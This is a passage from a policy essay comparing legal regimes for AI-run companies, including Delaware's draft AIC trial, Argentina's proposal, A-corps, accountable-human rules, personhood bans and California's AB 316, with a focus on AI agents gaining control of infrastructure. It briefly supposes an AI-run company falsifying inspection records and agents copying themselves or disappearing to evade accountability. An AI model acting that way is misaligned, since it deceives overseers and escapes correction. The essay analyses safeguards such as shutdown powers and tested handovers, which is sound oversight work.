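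A court would have to decide which section prevails. The shield bars making the member pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", which supports the owner. The duty to add capital would achieve little if it ended as soon as the company needed money, which supports the victims. If the victims are right and the member can pay, the owner bears the whole risk, and delegating to the agent is worthwhile only if the added chance of a leak is below 11%. If the shield prevails, the threshold rises back to 55%. Legislators could settle this with one sentence, and should do so before anyone forms an AIC.

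The answer would matter less if the member were a company with little money of its own. The draft also requires applicants to prove that they are adequately capitalised, but they do this before the test starts, and the draft doesn't require insurance.

### What the agent would be presumed to know

The draft would make it much easier to prove a case against the company. Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove when software makes the decisions. A court would therefore presume that the agent and the AIC knew any fact that the agent held or could derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that a sensible person could have foreseen.

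For example, the maker of Saltmarsh's valves might have published a warning on its website that one type of valve tends to crack. Saltmarsh could not easily argue in its defence that nobody had read the warning, because its agent could have found it or may have seen it in training. The first presumption may be too broad. A large language model can derive a huge number of facts if asked the right question, and a court would need a way to separate what the agent could have worked out from what it had reason to consider. The draft does not explain what evidence would overcome either presumption.

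The draft presumes knowledge for both the agent and the AIC, but it presumes intent only for the agent. A court might attribute the agent's intent to the AIC, because the draft makes the manager the company's legal agent. The presumptions could help Saltmarsh's victims win a judgment, but neither applies to the member, so they wouldn't add any money to pay it. They also weaken Hoel and Aguirre's objection that prosecutors would have to find a machine corporation's intentions in billions of documents.

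### Supervision and secrecy

The Secretary of State, or her designee, could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken or was about to break the law, had gone beyond the approved plan, or was harming the state or its residents. The member could appeal to the committee but no further. Creditors, the Secretary and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital or acting unlawfully.

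These are strong powers, and suspension has the advantage of being reversible. But they depend on an official in Delaware acting quickly, perhaps in response to harm in another state. The listed grounds do not specifically include harm to residents of Ohio, though the general ground of being "contrary to public policy" might cover it. The applicant would also have to describe its emergency measures for stopping the agent, but the draft does not require anyone to test them or to train people who could take over the work.

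The public would learn the AIC's name, its member's name, its purpose and that an AI agent manages it. A business dealing with the AIC would also learn when the test ends, how to complain and that the liability shield applies. Neither would learn how much capital the AIC had or which AI model it used. Everything the company submitted to its supervisors, including reports of accidents, would be exempt from public records requests. Supervisors could share these records with other agencies and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

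Some secrecy is reasonable, because a company's instructions to its agent might reveal its trading plans. The case for keeping accident reports secret is weaker, because a city thinking of hiring an AIC would want to know that another one had falsified its inspection records, even if the city where it happened had kept quiet. The record-keeping period also seems too short. Participants need to keep their records for only two years after leaving the trial, but some claims against a dissolved AIC can arrive up to three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution. An injured person who sued in the third year might find that the company had already deleted the agent's logs.

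An owner can already put an agent in charge of an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft looks better by comparison.

| Question | LLC run by an AI agent today | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable? | The company; the owner for her own misconduct, or if a court sets the company aside | The company; the member for its own misconduct or for letting the AIC exceed its purpose, and perhaps for more capital |
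| Who can switch the AI off? | Whoever controls the agent's hosting and instructions | The member, which must swear that it can; the state can order it to stop |
| What capital is required? | No minimum | An amount set by the Secretary of State, and enough for the business |
| What is public? | Neither the AI manager nor the owner's name | The AI manager, the member's name and the company's purpose |
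| Is infrastructure covered? | Only by the ordinary rules for that industry | By the same rules, unless the agency responsible agrees to waive them |

Owners would gain stronger protection from personal liability, exemptions from some rules, and more certainty that a court will accept an AI manager. In return, they would accept supervision and a capital requirement. Careful owners may find this fair, but an owner who wants to take risks with little money would do better with the LLC. Delaware's capital rules would therefore not cover the companies that most need them unless the state also applied them to AI-run LLCs.

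### Why a utility could take part

An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, so it could apply to run a power station, a port or a water system. The draft has no separate test for essential services and doesn't require anyone on the committee to know about them.

An AIC would have to follow every law that the committee had not specifically waived, and the committee could not waive a state agency's rule if that agency objected. Delaware's utility regulator could therefore keep all its requirements in place. Delaware also cannot waive federal law or the laws of other states. But existing approvals may never require anyone to ask whether a person is in charge, as the checks on buying infrastructure showed.

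One restriction that has received less attention is that an AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, including governments but not individuals. An agent like Luna could not use the trial to run a shop for the public, because nearly all of her customers are individuals, but a city could hire an AIC to run its pumping station. The rule protects consumers from bad purchases, but it still allows the operating contracts through which an organisation could most cheaply gain control of infrastructure. Thousands of residents might rely on that pumping station without being counterparties or receiving any of the required disclosures.

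### The argument over the bill

The bill's supporters think AI agents will do business whatever Delaware decides. They argue that giving agents a legal identity would make their actions traceable and give injured people somebody to sue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Spotlight Delaware reports that they also see the trial as a way to learn how autonomous businesses operate. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan to Fortune's business readers in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Nay's company and Patibanda-Sanchez's office both stand to gain from it, but the case for a small trial does not depend on their motives, because without one the first evidence about AI-run companies will come from unsupervised LLCs.

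Critics mostly object to the liability shield. TechSpot cites Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, who thought it was too generous and not well enough justified. The complaint is fair, because a trial could test AI managers just as well if the owners stayed fully liable. The owners' willingness to take part would then show how much they trusted their agents. Supporters could answer that few owners would join such a trial, and that those who wanted to use agents would choose LLCs instead. The capital requirement is the obvious compromise, but nobody can judge it until the Secretary of State sets a figure.

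On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, a letter asking for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. The committee's press release announced an investigation into "Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency". Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

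The inquiry may end soon. Comer's party lost the House in November, and *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) reports that the committee's incoming chair is Robert Garcia, a Democrat. Garcia could continue the inquiry, but he has started by preparing investigations of people close to the president. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the Delaware draft in the state legislature, and that its backers were expected to do so in 2027. It would then need three-fifths of each house, because it imposes an annual tax of $1,000 on each AIC.

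### Argentina's non-human corporations

Argentina's proposal takes the opposite approach to liability. Stanciuc's report describes a "non-human corporation" with a human legal representative and a human promoter who has unlimited liability. Reports conflict on which bill contains the scheme, so anyone relying on it should start from the official text and check what stage the bill has reached. The most important detail to look for is whether the representative or the promoter can overrule the AI.

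The human representative gives courts and officials someone to deal with. A representative who can only receive letters and sign forms has about as much control as a registered agent in Delaware. If she must approve major decisions, she could prevent much harm, but the company is then not fully AI-run.

The promoter's liability could make a wealthy founder very careful. If Saltmarsh had a promoter with $100 million, she would have to pay for the whole $50 million leak, so she would have good reason to fund human checks on the agent. A promoter with $50,000 in savings would add almost nothing to what the victims could collect. How well the scheme works therefore depends on who volunteers. Large firms may also be reluctant to let an executive accept this risk, so they might pay somebody poorer to do it.

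The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to the direction of such laws more than to their details. In a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he noted that companies, and in some countries rivers and gods, are already legal persons. Until now this has been a convenient fiction, because human executives or trustees have made the decisions. An AI system could make the decisions itself, manage a bank account and file lawsuits, so its legal personhood would no longer be a fiction. He asked what other countries would do if the United States allowed AI systems to run millions of companies that wanted to trade abroad.

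That question applies to Delaware even though its draft does not make the agent a legal person with its own property. (For drafting purposes, it does count the agent as a "person" when referring to the manager.) A government that refused to recognise AICs might lose trade and would still have to deal with AI-run LLCs, which look like any other foreign company. Harari's objection is strongest when the required human representative has the role only on paper, and weaker when that person makes the important decisions, because the old fiction would still roughly hold.

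### Tying agents to a company's assets

*How to Count AIs*, by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, begins with how hard it is to work out which AI did something. Unlike a human employee, who has one body and a name, an AI agent can copy itself, start temporary helpers, merge its work with other agents' work, or disappear.

Suppose that an AI agent at a port orders a crane to move too early, and the crane hits a ship. The agent is one of 400 copies of the same model. It had created a helper to plan the lift, and both have since shut down. Punishing the agent would therefore have no effect, and any punishment of the model would fall on the 399 other copies, which did nothing wrong.

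Arbel, Salib and Goldstein divide the problem in two. The first part is identifying the people behind an AI's action, so that the law can hold them responsible. The second is identifying a lasting unit with reasonably consistent goals, so that rewards and penalties affect later behaviour. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to do both. People would own it and AI agents would run it, and it could own property, make contracts and go to court. The port would have a contract with a particular A-corp, which would owe the damages whichever copy of the AI had given the order.

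They expect an A-corp's agents to behave well because its assets are at stake. Whoever runs an A-corp needs its money to achieve anything, and every mistake made in its name uses up some of that money. An agent in charge would therefore have a reason to share access only with careful agents whose goals were compatible with its own. Agents would sort themselves into companies with fairly stable aims, and no official would have to decide whether 400 copies were one agent or 400.

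The A-corp approach is clever, and businesses already use a simple version of it when they insist on a contract with a named company. It works less well for an A-corp with few assets, because its agents have little to protect. An agent might also put finishing its current task ahead of the company's future. Agents outside the system would remain untraceable unless banks, suppliers and landlords refused to deal with them. The law could encourage them to refuse by making anyone who trades with an unidentified agent bear the loss if the deal goes wrong.

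A-corps would also do little to limit the size of AI-run businesses. Copies of one model could run fifty A-corps that each looked independent, and all fifty might make the same mistake. The legal form would make it easier for AI-run organisations to own property and make contracts, in exchange for making them easier to sue. That is a good trade-off for a business that sells reports, but when an organisation runs a water supply, being able to replace it is much more useful than being able to sue it after a failure.

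### Requiring an accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre want each company to have an accountable human, and they want a registry of AI agents. *How to Count AIs* differs from them on who should make the decisions. An A-corp's owner could collect the profits and let the agents manage everything. Hoel and Aguirre think a human owner is not enough, and would require somebody who could direct the company.

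If their rule worked, an AI agent would no longer make the final decisions, so the first condition would not be met. The main risk is paid figureheads, which are an old problem. In 1998 a review for the British government estimated that the residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 people, held about 15,000 company directorships. One resident had held more than 1,300, far more than anyone could actually carry out, before an English court disqualified him.

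Serving as the accountable human for AI-run companies is more profitable for people who do it in bulk. Suppose a woman with $100,000 in savings earns $200 a year for each company, and each company has a 0.5% chance each year of a claim that would take everything she has. With one company, her expected loss of $500 a year exceeds her $200 fee. With 1,000 companies, she earns $200,000 a year and still cannot lose more than $100,000. If claims against different companies are independent, she breaks even at about 450 companies.

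A limit of ten companies per person would remove this advantage. She would earn $2,000 and have about a 5% chance of losing her savings, for an expected loss of about $4,900. A figurehead with no savings would accept the job anyway, so the law would also need to require personal assets or insurance. It could also require evidence that she does the work, such as a record of decisions she has changed. A regulator could call her without warning and ask what the company did last week.

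Even when everyone follows the rule, a company loses the speed and much of the saving that made an agent attractive if a person has to approve every decision. A narrower version would let the agent make routine decisions and require approval for large payments, new lines of business, changes to the agent's own instructions, and anything that could interrupt an essential service. The agent would then roughly be a limited manager, grade 4 on the scale from adviser to sole charge. Most useful experiments could still be run within these limits.

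The registry has to define what counts as one agent. If every copy needs its own entry, the crane operator has to register 400 agents, and many entries will be out of date within the hour, but a single entry for each model would reveal very little. Registering authority would be more practical. Each entry would record that an AI agent controls a particular account, private key or control system, and would name the company the agent acts for and the person who can stop it. Regulators could then search for every water system that depends on the same supplier's agents. A compulsory registry would still miss anyone who chose not to register, but it would make honest operators easier to find, and failing to register would be an offence.

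### Personhood bans and California's AB 316

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among the US states that have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah's law covers AI along with bodies of water, plants and the weather.

Such laws would prevent a court or agency from treating an AI system as the owner of a building, but they would probably not stop an AI-run company from owning one. If Quayside Ltd bought a warehouse in Idaho, the company would be the owner, so its AI agent would not need any rights of its own. The bans concern whether AI systems deserve rights, but the danger to infrastructure comes from AI systems making the decisions.

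A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 goes further and would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and from owning or controlling property. An owner could get around the ban on AI managers by keeping the title herself and letting the AI make the decisions. The bill might also have little effect on companies formed in other states, because courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management.

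California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument in the chatbot case and lost. Defendants can still argue, for example, that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

AB 316 is valuable because it applies to ordinary companies and needs no new legal form. It also reaches developers, who may have far more money than the company that used their model. But it only removes a defence. The injured person still has to prove the rest of her case, and the law does not make an owner pay the debts of a company with no assets. If a Delaware AIC injured somebody in California, its member might argue that the AIC, not the member, had used the agent. The claimant could reply that the member chose the agent and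 had the power to change its training. A court would then have to decide how far Delaware's liability shield applied to an injury in California.

### Rules that follow the asset

All these proposals set rules for the organisation or its software. For infrastructure, setting rules for the asset would be more effective, because an owner who dislikes the rules for AICs can choose an LLC, or form a company abroad to avoid both sets of rules, but the pumping station stays in the same jurisdiction.

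Such a rule could apply whenever an AI agent would make the main operating decisions for a service that users could not replace before they came to serious harm. It would need to cover purchases, operating contracts and software, since an agent could gain control through any of them. Before the agent started work, the regulator would approve a named person with the power to overrule it and a plan for running the service without it. The operator would show that the plan works by switching the agent off for a full day at least once a year, in conditions where a mistake would not cause harm. The operator would also keep enough money in reserve to pay for a replacement operator.

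A standby crew and up-to-date records would be expensive for small operators. In the invented example of Tidegate, which runs a city's water supply, they cost $3 million a year, which a village water company could not afford. Several small systems could share a crew, as long as they were unlikely to need it at the same time. The regulator could also exempt agents that only give advice, or that work within limits enforced by a separate control system, as Google's cooling system did.

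The table compares the rules by the six conditions for control over infrastructure. Most of the rules would only make a condition harder to meet, not impossible. The costs are rough judgements.

| Rule | Condition it would affect | Cost to useful experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's capital requirement | The fifth, because risky delegation becomes less attractive; no effect on LLCs | Depends on the minimum; a high one would exclude start-ups |
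| Delaware's power to suspend or dissolve an AIC | The sixth, if somebody else can run the service | Low |
| Argentina's promoter with unlimited liability | The fifth, if the promoter is wealthy | High for founders with savings to lose |
| A-corps | The sixth, by giving courts assets to seize; they make the second easier to meet | Low |
| Accountable human with real power | The first, unless the person is a figurehead | Moderate; high if she must approve routine decisions |
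| Compulsory registry of agents' authority | None directly, but regulators could see the first and fifth sooner | Low |
| State bans on AI personhood | The second, but only for an AI system that owns property in its own name | Almost none |
| Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers | The first, unless a person keeps the title and the agent decides | High |
| California's AB 316 | The fifth, slightly, because careless use costs more | Low |
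| Approval and a tested handover for essential services | The fifth and sixth | None for shops and online businesses; high for small utilities |
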